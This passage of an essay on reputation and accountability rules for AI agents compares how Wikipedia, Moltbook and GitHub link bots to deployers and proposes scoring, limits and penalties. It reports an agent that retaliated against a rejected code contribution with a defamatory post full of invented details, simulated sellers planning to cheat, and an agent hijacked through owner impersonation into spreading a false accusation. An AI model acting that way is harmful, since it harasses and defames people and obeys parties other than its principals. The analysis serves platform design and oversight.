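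The objection is right about a deployer's first dealings. If K7 is new, a customer can learn almost nothing from the code about what K7 intends. The code helps later, because K7 can't escape the record of what its agents did. Without a rental market, the deployer can commit the $440 theft only once on each platform before a ban, instead of repeating it under new names. That is a large improvement, although it doesn't help the first victim.

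Limits on the action itself can protect that victim. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt for the person, and a way to undo the result. These measures also work when an agent carries no credential. Loosemore expects this to be common, because an agent using a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer.

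## How Wikipedia, GitHub and Moltbook tie bots to people

Wikipedia, GitHub and Moltbook connect automated accounts to people through declared names, email addresses and social media accounts. These are much easier to invent or replace than personhood credentials, which none of the three platforms started with.

| Platform | Does the deployer's good name lift the bot? | Who answers for misconduct? | Are one deployer's bots counted together? |
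|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Informally, when volunteers decide whether to approve it | The deployer, whose account is public | Yes, in discussions and votes |
| Moltbook at launch | Readers could see a linked social media account, if there was one | The agent, through its own score | No |
| GitHub | As far as each project's maintainers choose | The account's owner, whose name need not be public | Only in a limit on free accounts |

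### Wikipedia's named operators

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits pages automatically, for example to repair broken links. Under Wikipedia's bot policy as it stood in May 2024, deployers, called operators, should run each bot from a separate account. The account must show that it belongs to a bot, usually with a name that ends in "Bot", and its user page must prominently identify the operator's own account. The operator is responsible for the bot's edits and must repair any damage.

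Suppose a bot makes 10,000 edits overnight and gets 1% of them wrong. At two minutes a page, fixing them takes more than three hours. Under the policy, the person who could have prevented the errors has to fix them. If that person has disappeared, other volunteers have to do the work, so it makes sense to find out who is responsible before the bot starts.

On the English Wikipedia, a volunteer committee called the Bot Approvals Group approves bots, usually after a short trial. Approval covers a particular task, and the operator normally needs to file a new request for a completely new one, such as using a bot approved for correcting dates to write biographies.

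In this linked record, the bot's edits have their own history, so nobody confuses them with the operator's writing, but the operator still takes the blame for them. Running more bots also doesn't give an operator more votes. The bot policy of Wikispecies, a sister project that catalogues species, treats a bot as an alternative account of its operator, and the English Wikipedia forbids people from using several accounts to pose as several participants in a discussion.

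The system works best for programs that repeat one narrow task. A trial of fifty edits is good evidence of how a link-repair bot will behave, but weaker evidence of how a general-purpose agent will respond when another editor deletes its work. The policy exempts tools that don't count as bots. Someone who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot is using a tool, while an agent that picks articles and saves its own edits is a bot. A person who approves a hundred suggested edits an hour is harder to classify. An undeclared agent on an ordinary account avoids the process until a volunteer notices it.

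### Moltbook's unverified owners

Moltbook required much less. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum for agents only. Agents registered with an API key, which a program uses as a password. Linking an agent to a human was optional. Votes on an agent's posts and comments determined its karma score. Each agent therefore had its own record, and some also had a visible link to a person.

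Owners claimed their Moltbook agents through accounts on the social network X. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) classified 18,651 of these accounts. About 31% had no followers, and another 7% had names made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic registration. Only 6% had 1,000 followers or more. The owner of an account with no followers would lose almost nothing by abandoning it, but such an account doesn't prove deceit, since people who never use X might open one just to claim an agent.

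The study also compared agents' names to find those that might share a deployer. It removed numbers and common endings such as "bot", then grouped agents when at least three had the same remaining name. Of 22,020 agents, 31% belonged to such groups. The largest, "coalition_node", had 167 members. Names are weak evidence of who deployed an agent. Many of the 125 agents grouped under "Gpt" could easily have had different deployers, and a deployer who wanted to hide a fleet would choose unrelated names.

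Moltbook had trouble even keeping humans out. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that the site couldn't verify whether an agent was AI or "just a human with a script". Agents had to pass a CAPTCHA before posting, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people could solve it by hand or with a language model. CTech also reported that people could publish while posing as AI.

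The exposed database also made it harder to assign blame. Wiz found that outsiders could read and change the platform's data, which included the agents' API keys. A stranger could have posted as someone else's agent or rewritten its earlier posts. A platform that passes blame to deployers must be able to show that its records of their agents' actions are accurate.

Even reliable links to owners would not have prevented all manipulation. *When Agents Talk* argues that a few malicious people can influence many agents at once, often without the deployers' knowledge. If someone hides an instruction to promote an opinion in a popular post, and fifty agents with fifty honest owners follow it, a count of deployers would correctly come to fifty, even though the opinion came from one person.

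### GitHub's responsible owners

GitHub, a website where developers share and review code, takes a position between these two. Its terms of service have long allowed "machine accounts" if a human sets up the account, accepts the terms for it and takes responsibility for its actions. A person may have one free machine account and one free personal account. The terms don't require the machine account's profile to name its owner, so other users may not know whom to contact.

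Credit for code is more flexible because a contribution can list several authors, so a developer can name an agent alongside themselves. When GitHub introduced its own coding agent in 2025, it listed the agent as the author and the person who had assigned the task as co-author. Someone who later finds a fault can see which software wrote the code and whom to ask about it. But many coding tools work through the developer's own account, and unless someone adds the agent's name, the developer gets all the credit and blame.

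Individual projects can set stricter rules. Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, depends on volunteer maintainers to review proposed changes. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project was receiving a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. It now requires a human to take part in any new contribution and to show that they understand it.

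A project could also let trusted contributors vouch for newcomers. To avoid the runaway vouching that Douceur described, it could let each person vouch for only two unproven newcomers at a time and suspend that right if either misbehaved. Such a rule would still exclude a talented student who knew nobody in the project.

### The agent that matplotlib turned away

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, offered matplotlib a small change to make some of its code run faster. Willison (2026) noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which suggested that it ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's maintainers, closed the pull request under the rule about human involvement.

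The maintainers had also reserved the task for beginners, which the project does so that new programmers can learn and perhaps stay. Shambaugh explained in a follow-up post that describing the problem and measuring the possible improvement had taken him longer than fixing it himself would have. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers pay dues to established members, but here established members were spending their own time to teach a newcomer, which makes little sense if the newcomer may vanish next week.

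The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and looked for personal information about him. The post accused him of insecurity and prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable".

Nobody knew who had deployed the agent, and no AI company could switch it off, because OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines. Shambaugh asked the deployer to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove they controlled the agent by posting a secret code on one of its accounts. A reader helped him reconstruct the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, published the attack 8 hours in, and went on offering code to other projects afterward.

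About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post attacking him instead of to his account of the dispute or the full discussion. The maintainers later decided that the proposed improvement was too fragile to be worth adding, so they would have rejected it from a human too.

### What the deployer admitted

The deployer came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In his fourth post, Shambaugh reports that they described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had run it on an isolated virtual machine to protect their own data, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

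The deployer had also protected their own name. Comments from the forum Hacker News, reproduced in *Hit Agent*, quote the deployer as saying they gave the agent "several of its own accounts but none of mine". The deployer expected that "at worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change). One commenter called this a double standard, because the deployer had protected themselves from a misbehaving agent and then released it on strangers' projects.

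The deployer gave the agent minimal supervision. When it reported comments from maintainers, the deployer usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the attack drew criticism, they told the agent to "act more professional", but they left it running and never explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology to Shambaugh, which began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

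The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole", but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the deployer said they didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared. In the die-roll experiments, there was a similar pattern among people who only set a goal.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The long stretch of activity and the speed of the research support the first explanation. But nobody has private logs to check the deployer's account against, and the deployer had an obvious reason to play down their involvement.

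Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters little to the public, because the attack shows that harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. One reader objected that it matters a great deal, since people can pass off deliberate abuse as a software error. For a platform, the explanation affects how severe the penalty should be more than who should receive it, because in all three explanations a person set up the account and chose what it could do. A deliberate attack might justify a permanent ban, while a careless deployer might lose the right to run unsupervised agents.

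In a GitHub comment, the agent argued for leniency, claiming that a boss can discipline or dismiss an employee, while a deployer can do little to an autonomous agent except add an instruction. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it. The argument is also wrong, because the deployer could have turned the agent off on the first day.

Shambaugh eventually asked the deployer to do that, and asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. The account then went inactive. Shambaugh had found clues to the deployer's location but didn't publish them because he wanted to avoid a witch hunt. So the deployer's own accounts show no trace of the attack, and the deployer could start again under another name.

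### What each design would have changed

Because the agent had a separate record, maintainers of other projects could look up crabby-rathbun, read about the attack and refuse the agent's code. But the bad record belonged to an account the deployer had been prepared to lose from the start.

Under a rule that agents inherit their deployer's record, the agent would have worked from the deployer's own GitHub account, and the attack would have appeared alongside their other work. Someone with a professional reputation to protect would probably have read the agent's posts before they went out. The deployer kept the agent away from their accounts, which suggests that they understood the risk. However, a deployer with no reputation could have satisfied this rule by opening a new personal account.

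In the same week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the dispute and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Within days, the site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter publicly took responsibility. The agent's attack stayed online even after the agent had published an apology. Software produced the false statements in both cases, but only Ars Technica and its reporter had reputations they wanted to protect. Two cases can't prove that this made the difference, and a news organisation also has editors and legal duties that an anonymous hobbyist doesn't.

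Treating unlinked agents as one party would not have helped Shambaugh much. A shared limit on contributions from unknown accounts could have saved maintainers time, but the agent didn't need anyone's trust to publish a blog post attacking him. Stricter limits would also have meant more refusals, and a refusal set off the attack. One of Shambaugh's readers suggested charging agents $100 in bitcoin for each contribution. An agent that offered 20 changes a day would cost its deployer $2,000 a day, which would end most careless experiments and probably most useful ones.

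A linked record would have helped most after the attack. If GitHub had known who the deployer was, Shambaugh could have asked it to contact them on the first day instead of waiting six days. GitHub could also have suspended any other agents they ran, without naming them publicly. The first post would still have gone out, but the deployer would have known beforehand that they could lose more than one spare account over an attack.

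The link would also have to cover what an agent does outside its code contributions. The agent's blog was on a GitHub address, so GitHub could have treated the attack as a breach of its own rules. If the blog had been elsewhere, a record limited to code would have shown only a rejected contribution. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop proposed "responsibility anchors", identity markers and audit trails that stay with an agent as it moves between systems. Shambaugh wants governments to go further by setting rules for identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding deployers liable, and by requiring platforms to enforce those rules.

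### Few cases and many volunteers

Nine months after the attack, researchers still had no obvious collection of similar cases to study. In November 2026, Matias (2026) asked on social media whether anyone was gathering examples of agents used for harassment, which he expected to become more common. The matplotlib case became famous partly because its target, Shambaugh, recognised that he was dealing with an agent, had experimented with similar software, and had several hours that day to write a reply. A victim without those advantages might never have learned what had happened.

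Uneventful cases leave even less evidence. If a maintainer rejects an agent's code and the deployer tells the agent to move on, nobody writes about it. So the case proves that a deployer can use a separate record to avoid the consequences of an attack, but not how often this happens. Wikipedia's experience has the opposite bias, because its approved bots belong to people who were willing to identify themselves and ask permission. Good behaviour among those bots would be weak evidence of how agents behave when their deployers prefer to stay hidden.

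Wikipedia and matplotlib also depend on unpaid work. If an agent offers 20 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, volunteers must spend five hours a day reviewing them. A commercial marketplace could pay reviewers from its fees, but approving each bot individually, as Wikipedia does, would still be hard at Moltbook's scale. At half an hour each, reviewing 1.5 million agents would take one full-time worker about 375 years, while reviewing the 17,000 people behind them would take a little over four years.

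## Setting the rule: how much credit and blame to pass on

Wikipedia's volunteers can discuss each bot's deployer, but a platform with 17,000 deployers needs a rule it can apply without discussion. Writing one involves six decisions: how much harm an agent could do, whether to link agents to their deployers, how much trust a new agent starts with, what limits a deployer's agents share, how to penalize deployers for misconduct, and how deployers can appeal. A platform will probably get some of these wrong at first, so it also needs to know what signs of mistakes to watch for.

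### How much harm an agent could do

The platform should start by estimating the most an agent could take or damage before anyone notices. If the freight-data agent fills ten $15 orders a day and customers take two days to notice that the data is junk, it can take $300. If it also books shipments, it may hold $1,000 of customers' money. A bad forum post usually wastes a few seconds of each reader's time, unless it harasses someone. A malicious code change can go unnoticed for months and reach everyone who installs the software.

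The rule should also depend on what the platform can enforce, because a platform with less power over an agent has more need for a way to act against its deployer. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can switch off its own agents. A marketplace can suspend an agent's account and withhold payments, but it can't remove a blog post that the agent published elsewhere.

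If one incident costs far more than the estimate, customers are probably trusting agents with bigger jobs than the platform expected, or taking longer to notice problems.

### Whether to link agents to their deployers

A platform can do without links if an agent's own stake and future income are worth more than the most damage it could do. Otherwise, it can require links for every agent or only for agents that take orders above a certain size. A threshold lets in people who can't get a credential, as long as their agents take only small orders.

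Customers may not make the connection themselves and avoid all of a cheat's agents. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested a similar question. Each simulated society had two arbitrarily named teams, usually of four agents each. For ten rounds, every agent divided points between a teammate and an outsider. The agents then made one-off decisions in which they could also keep points for themselves. In one test, run on 15 OpenAI models with six societies each, the agents learned that a teammate had been caught cheating. On 14 of the models, they then gave the cheat almost nothing. But on 14 models, their preference for uninvolved teammates over outsiders changed by less than one point out of ten.

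The agents in this test were judging their own team, and a shared deployer is a much better reason for suspicion than a shared team name. Still, a platform that wants one agent's misconduct to affect the deployer's other agents should apply the penalty itself.

Showing the deployer's rating next to the agent's could also mislead some customers. Chen gave agents a history in which each team favoured its own members, but one teammate had been stingy and one outsider generous. Agents running on the 11 stronger models favoured the generous outsider, while those on the four smallest favoured the stingy teammate. Customers whose shopping agents run on small models may similarly rely on a deployer's good rating when the agent's own record is poor.

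If a platform doesn't link agents to the people who deploy them, it should worry when new agents with familiar payment details or instructions appear soon after each ban. A platform that requires these links should count how many applicants give up at the identity check.

### How much trust a new agent starts with

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to score an identity. It starts with one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one, and the platform adds the real ones:

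score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2).

The score estimates the chance that an identity's next outcome will be good. It is the share of good outcomes in the identity's record after adding one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. A new identity therefore scores 0.50, and one with seven good outcomes and one bad scores 0.80. The imaginary outcomes prevent a single success from producing a perfect score. The score is the average of the beta distribution, a curve that gives the method its name and shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the outcomes so far.

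Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, extended the method to ratings with more than two levels and let the platform choose the starting assumption. With only good and bad outcomes, their formula becomes

score = (good + C × a)/(good + bad + C),

where a is the starting score and C is its weight, measured in imaginary outcomes. They note that a larger C can represent information from another reputation system. A deployer's record can serve as that information, which makes it possible for an agent to inherit part of it.

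Suppose a deployer has 190 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, then launches an agent that has 5 good outcomes and 3 bad ones.

| Rule | Starting score (a) | Weight (C) | Agent's score after eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | 0.95 | 200 | (5 + 190)/(8 + 200) = 0.94 |
| Partial inheritance | 0.95 | 10 | (5 + 9.5)/(8 + 10) = 0.81 |
| Separate record | 0.50 | 2 | (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.60 |

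The agent failed three times out of eight, but under full inheritance those failures would hardly change the score its customers see. Partial inheritance gives the agent the same starting score, but its own results count for more as they accumulate. If the deployer's record has a weight of 10, meaning it counts as much as ten of the agent's outcomes, it makes up half of the score after ten outcomes and a tenth after 90.

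The platform can choose C by testing several values on past agents. For each value, it can calculate what each agent's score would have been after ten outcomes, then keep the value whose scores best predict the next ten. It may also want to lower a, because a deployer's ratings are better evidence that the deployer is honest than that its software works. If the agent in the example started halfway between 0.95 and 0.50, its score after eight outcomes would be 0.68.

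Partial inheritance can reward deployers for replacing a struggling agent. Suppose the platform adds the agent's eight outcomes to the deployer's record, bringing it to 195 good and 13 bad. A replacement would start at 0.94, while the old agent has a score of 0.81. To remove this incentive, the platform can give the old agent's score to a replacement that does the same job. If the deployer shows that the software is different, the platform can treat the change like any other major update.

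Credit should also depend on the kind of work. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the Binding Agent ID system described earlier, simulated 100 participants working in five areas. Attackers first built good reputations in writing code, then moved to checking code for security flaws and did bad work there. When each participant had a single score for all five areas, 37.6% of attacks succeeded, which was worse than the 21.8% that succeeded when customers chose at random. When participants had a separate score for each area, 21.6% succeeded. The participants followed fixed rules and were not language models, so the percentages may not carry over to real agents.

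Honest newcomers also need a way to make their first sale. The freight-data buyer needs a 60% chance of good data to pay $15, so a new agent with a score of 0.50 would get no sales at that price. The agent could pay its dues by taking $2.50 off its first sale. The buyer would break even at $12.50, and one good delivery would raise the agent's score to 0.67, enough to charge the full price.

That assumes half of all new agents are good. If fraudsters keep opening accounts, the real share will be lower, and customers who believe the 0.50 will lose money. Jøsang and Haller suggest starting newcomers at the community's average score, perhaps with an adjustment. That is too generous where agents can easily change names, because any agent with a below-average score could improve it by starting again. The average result of past newcomers over their first few sales would be a better guide.

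The starting trust is too high if agents from well-rated deployers do worse than their scores predict. If hardly any unknown deployers make a first sale, either the starting trust is too low or customers never see the new agents.

### What limits a deployer's agents share

Any limit that would grow with the number of agents should apply to the deployer instead. This includes limits on money at risk (as in the earlier example of 500 agents with separate allowances), votes, contributions awaiting review, and tolerance for early mistakes. If a platform ignores each new agent's first three bad deliveries, a deployer with 20 agents can make 60 without penalty.

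Limits on order size deal with a different kind of cheating. When Lei and colleagues questioned their simulated sellers, 43% of the answers revealed plans to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings were visible. In 23%, sellers planned to build a record on small deals and cheat on a bigger one. A platform could limit each order to twice the largest one the agent has completed successfully. An agent whose first order was for $15 would have to complete six orders, each twice as large as the last, before it could accept one for $960.

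The shared limit is too tight if honest deployers often turn away work because they have reached it. A more worrying sign is a group of agents with little previous activity all taking their largest orders in the same week.

### What misconduct costs the deployer

Suppose the deployer in the illustration launches 20 agents one after another, and each has five good outcomes and three bad ones before the deployer drops it. The platform adds every outcome to the deployer's record, which becomes 290 good and 70 bad, so the score is still 0.81. If each agent's last job was a $440 theft, the deployer has stolen $8,800 and still looks reliable.

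However many times this pattern repeats, the score can't fall below 0.625, because five of every eight outcomes are good. That is still above the freight-data buyer's cutoff of 0.60. Giving recent outcomes more weight helps only a little. If each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the score after 20 agents is about 0.68. Gatta and colleagues found a similar weakness when a single agent could keep its name and average a bad rating in with its others.

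The platform could count a proven theft as 50 bad outcomes. If the first agent's three failures were all thefts, the deployer's score would immediately drop to 0.55. But 45 more good sales would bring it back to 0.60. An agent that fills one small order every ten minutes could make those sales in under eight hours.

Serious misconduct therefore needs a separate penalty that later good ratings can't cancel. The platform can take the deployer's stake, suspend all of the deployer's agents, or make the deployer compensate the victim. As with stakes, the deployer should lose more than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of proving it.

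In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, only 2.9% of attacks succeeded under their preferred design, which linked reputations across related areas of work and took participants' deposits when the system had proof of fraud. Without the forfeits, 33.3% succeeded, more than when each area had entirely separate scores. With forfeits, attackers lost money when the system could prove half of the bad work, but when it could prove only a quarter, 8.7% of attacks succeeded and attackers made a small profit. Zhang and colleagues would let participants with good reputations deposit less, but never so little that they could gain more from one attack than they would forfeit.

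Ordinary complaints are a different matter, because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this problem. A seller's reputation r runs from 0 to 1, and in each round it falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform tolerates, c sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that customers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. They set τ at about 7.5% and λ at about 3.6. A seller with a perfect reputation therefore loses 4.6 times as much as one with none for the same excess complaints.

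They tested the penalty in simulated markets of 30 merchants that ran on language models and wrote their own product listings. Under the new penalty, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 96% under the beta method and 91% under a strong penalty with no tolerance. The platform never learned which listings were true. The new penalty also gave the best balance between protecting buyers and sparing honest sellers on all four models tested. These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about when customers complain, which a real platform would have to check against its own refunds.

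The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest when a falling score also triggered a prompt to reconsider recent choices that might have hurt their reputation or sales. When the merchants kept that prompt in memory, invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points on the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points on the other two. A generic prompt at the same moments had no effect. So a platform should tell the deployer quickly when an agent's score falls, and put the warning where the agent will read it.

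Other experiments with language-model agents also favour enforceable penalties over reputation. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 to play four sellers and four customers in a market for expert services. The sellers knew what each customer needed and could overcharge them or sell them the wrong service. Over 16 rounds, letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had only small effects on honesty and no consistent effect on overall welfare. In one-round markets, every customer entered the market when a rule forced sellers to solve the customer's problem. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared ways of getting six models to cooperate in four games where each player gains by being selfish. Contracts that attached payments to particular actions were the most effective, along with a mediator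 that could play on the agents' behalf.

These experiments don't show that ratings are useless. Customers in Erlei and Meub's markets saw no public ratings and knew only how sellers had treated them. In Lei and colleagues' simulated market, buyers could afford everything on sale, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales. This probably makes the deposit look better compared with ratings than it would in a market where customers can go elsewhere.

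A penalty is too small if the same deployers keep incurring it. If careful deployers stop launching agents after other people's agents cause trouble, the penalty may be too large or too unpredictable.

### Appeals, hijacked agents and recovery

A platform will accuse some honest deployers. The system simulated by Zhang and colleagues caught 95% of attackers but had a false-positive rate of 55%. They say it would need better thresholds, appeals and human oversight before anyone used it. Suppose a platform with 1,000 agents, 20 of them dishonest, used a test with those error rates. The test would flag 19 dishonest agents and about 540 honest ones. Even if the false-positive rate were only 5%, 49 of the 68 flagged agents would be honest.

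The platform should therefore act quickly against the agent but more slowly against the deployer. It can stop the agent and freeze disputed payments within minutes, then wait for a person to review the evidence before it marks the deployer's record or suspends other agents. The deployer should be able to see the accusation and the relevant logs. If one agent might be part of coordinated fraud, the platform can temporarily lower the deployer's shared limit instead of stopping every agent.

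Deployers also need a way to answer individual ratings. Xiong and colleagues explain that on ERC-8004, anyone can reply to a rating, and the reviewer can withdraw it. The registry marks withdrawn ratings but doesn't delete them. A private platform could do the same and also leave a rating out of the score if the deployer wins an appeal.

Hijackings are harder to judge. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher impersonated an agent's owner, told the agent that a named person was planning violence, and instructed it to warn as many people as possible. The agent emailed its entire contact list and others, and tried to get the accusation onto Moltbook, although its real owner had given no such instruction.

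Under the compromise suggested earlier, the platform would stop the agent and leave the deployer's record clean. The agent should stay suspended until someone fixes the weakness. Clearing the deployer doesn't help the person the agent defamed, so the platform should also require that a correction be sent to everyone who received the accusation. If a deployer restarts an agent without fixing a weakness the platform has warned them about, the next hijacking should count against them.

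A dishonest deployer could also stage a hijacking by hiding instructions on a web page and sending the agent to read it. Logs would show that the instructions came from outside, but not who wrote them. The platform could excuse one harmful hijacking per deployer per year and count any others against the deployer, whoever caused them. This rule will occasionally be unfair to an unlucky deployer, who could buy insurance or give the agent less access.

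Recovery should depend on time as well as good conduct. Under Jøsang and Ismail's method, each new outcome can reduce the weight of earlier ones. If each reduces it by 1%, a bad outcome loses half its weight after 69 more outcomes, which a busy agent could produce in a day. Jøsang and Haller instead reduce the weight once per period. If old outcomes lose 10% of their weight each month, a bad one loses half its weight after six or seven months, however many small jobs the agent does.

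But if no new outcomes arrive, this method gradually returns every score to its starting point. A suspended deployer could wait for a bad record to fade, while an honest one who took a year off would lose most of the benefit of a good record. The platform can avoid the first problem by pausing the fading during a suspension.

How a platform announces its decision may also affect whether victims come back. In another of Chen's tests, two teammates repeatedly mistreated an agent while the rest of the team went along with it. On 14 of 15 models, a public reprimand from the rest of the team did more to restore the victim's identification with the team than an apology or the return of the stolen points. Victims on the strong models still gave the offenders almost nothing. The closest marketplace equivalent is a public decision against the cheat, though nobody seems to have tested whether that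 reassures customers in the same way.

If deployers win most of their appeals, the platform is accusing too many people. If they win almost none, the platform should check whether honest deployers can get the evidence they need.

### Posts, paid services and code

The best combination depends on what an agent could damage and what is in short supply.

| Decision | Low-stakes posts | Paid services | Code contributions |
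|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the deployer | Private code | Required above a small order size | A responsible person known to the host |
| Starting trust | Same for every agent | Part of the deployer's record for similar work | Based mainly on accepted work in the same project |
| Shared limit | One vote and a daily posting limit | Money held before customers can check the work | Changes awaiting review |
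| Cost of serious misconduct | Suspension of all the deployer's agents | Compensation, loss of stake, suspension | Loss of the right to run unsupervised agents, or a ban |

For low-stakes posting, it is probably enough to give each agent its own record and have all of a deployer's agents share the same limits. Readers can judge most posts for themselves, so there is little reason to give a new agent its deployer's good reputation. But readers can't tell whether fifty agents who agree belong to one person, so the platform has to count deployers rather than agents. Ordinary bad posts can affect only the agent's score, while harassment should affect the deployer.

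Paid services benefit most from partial inheritance, because customers pay before they know whether the work is good. A deployer's record gives customers some reason to try a new agent, and the shared money limit keeps the deployer from multiplying that trust by making more copies of the agent. Deployers without a record can start with small orders or post a stake.

For code contributions, the main shortage is reviewers' time. If each change takes 15 minutes to review and each deployer can have only two changes waiting, a careless deployer can take up at most half an hour before a maintainer decides whether to accept more. Good work on one project should earn little credit on another, and almost none for security work, because one bad security change can do more damage than hundreds of good changes can offset.
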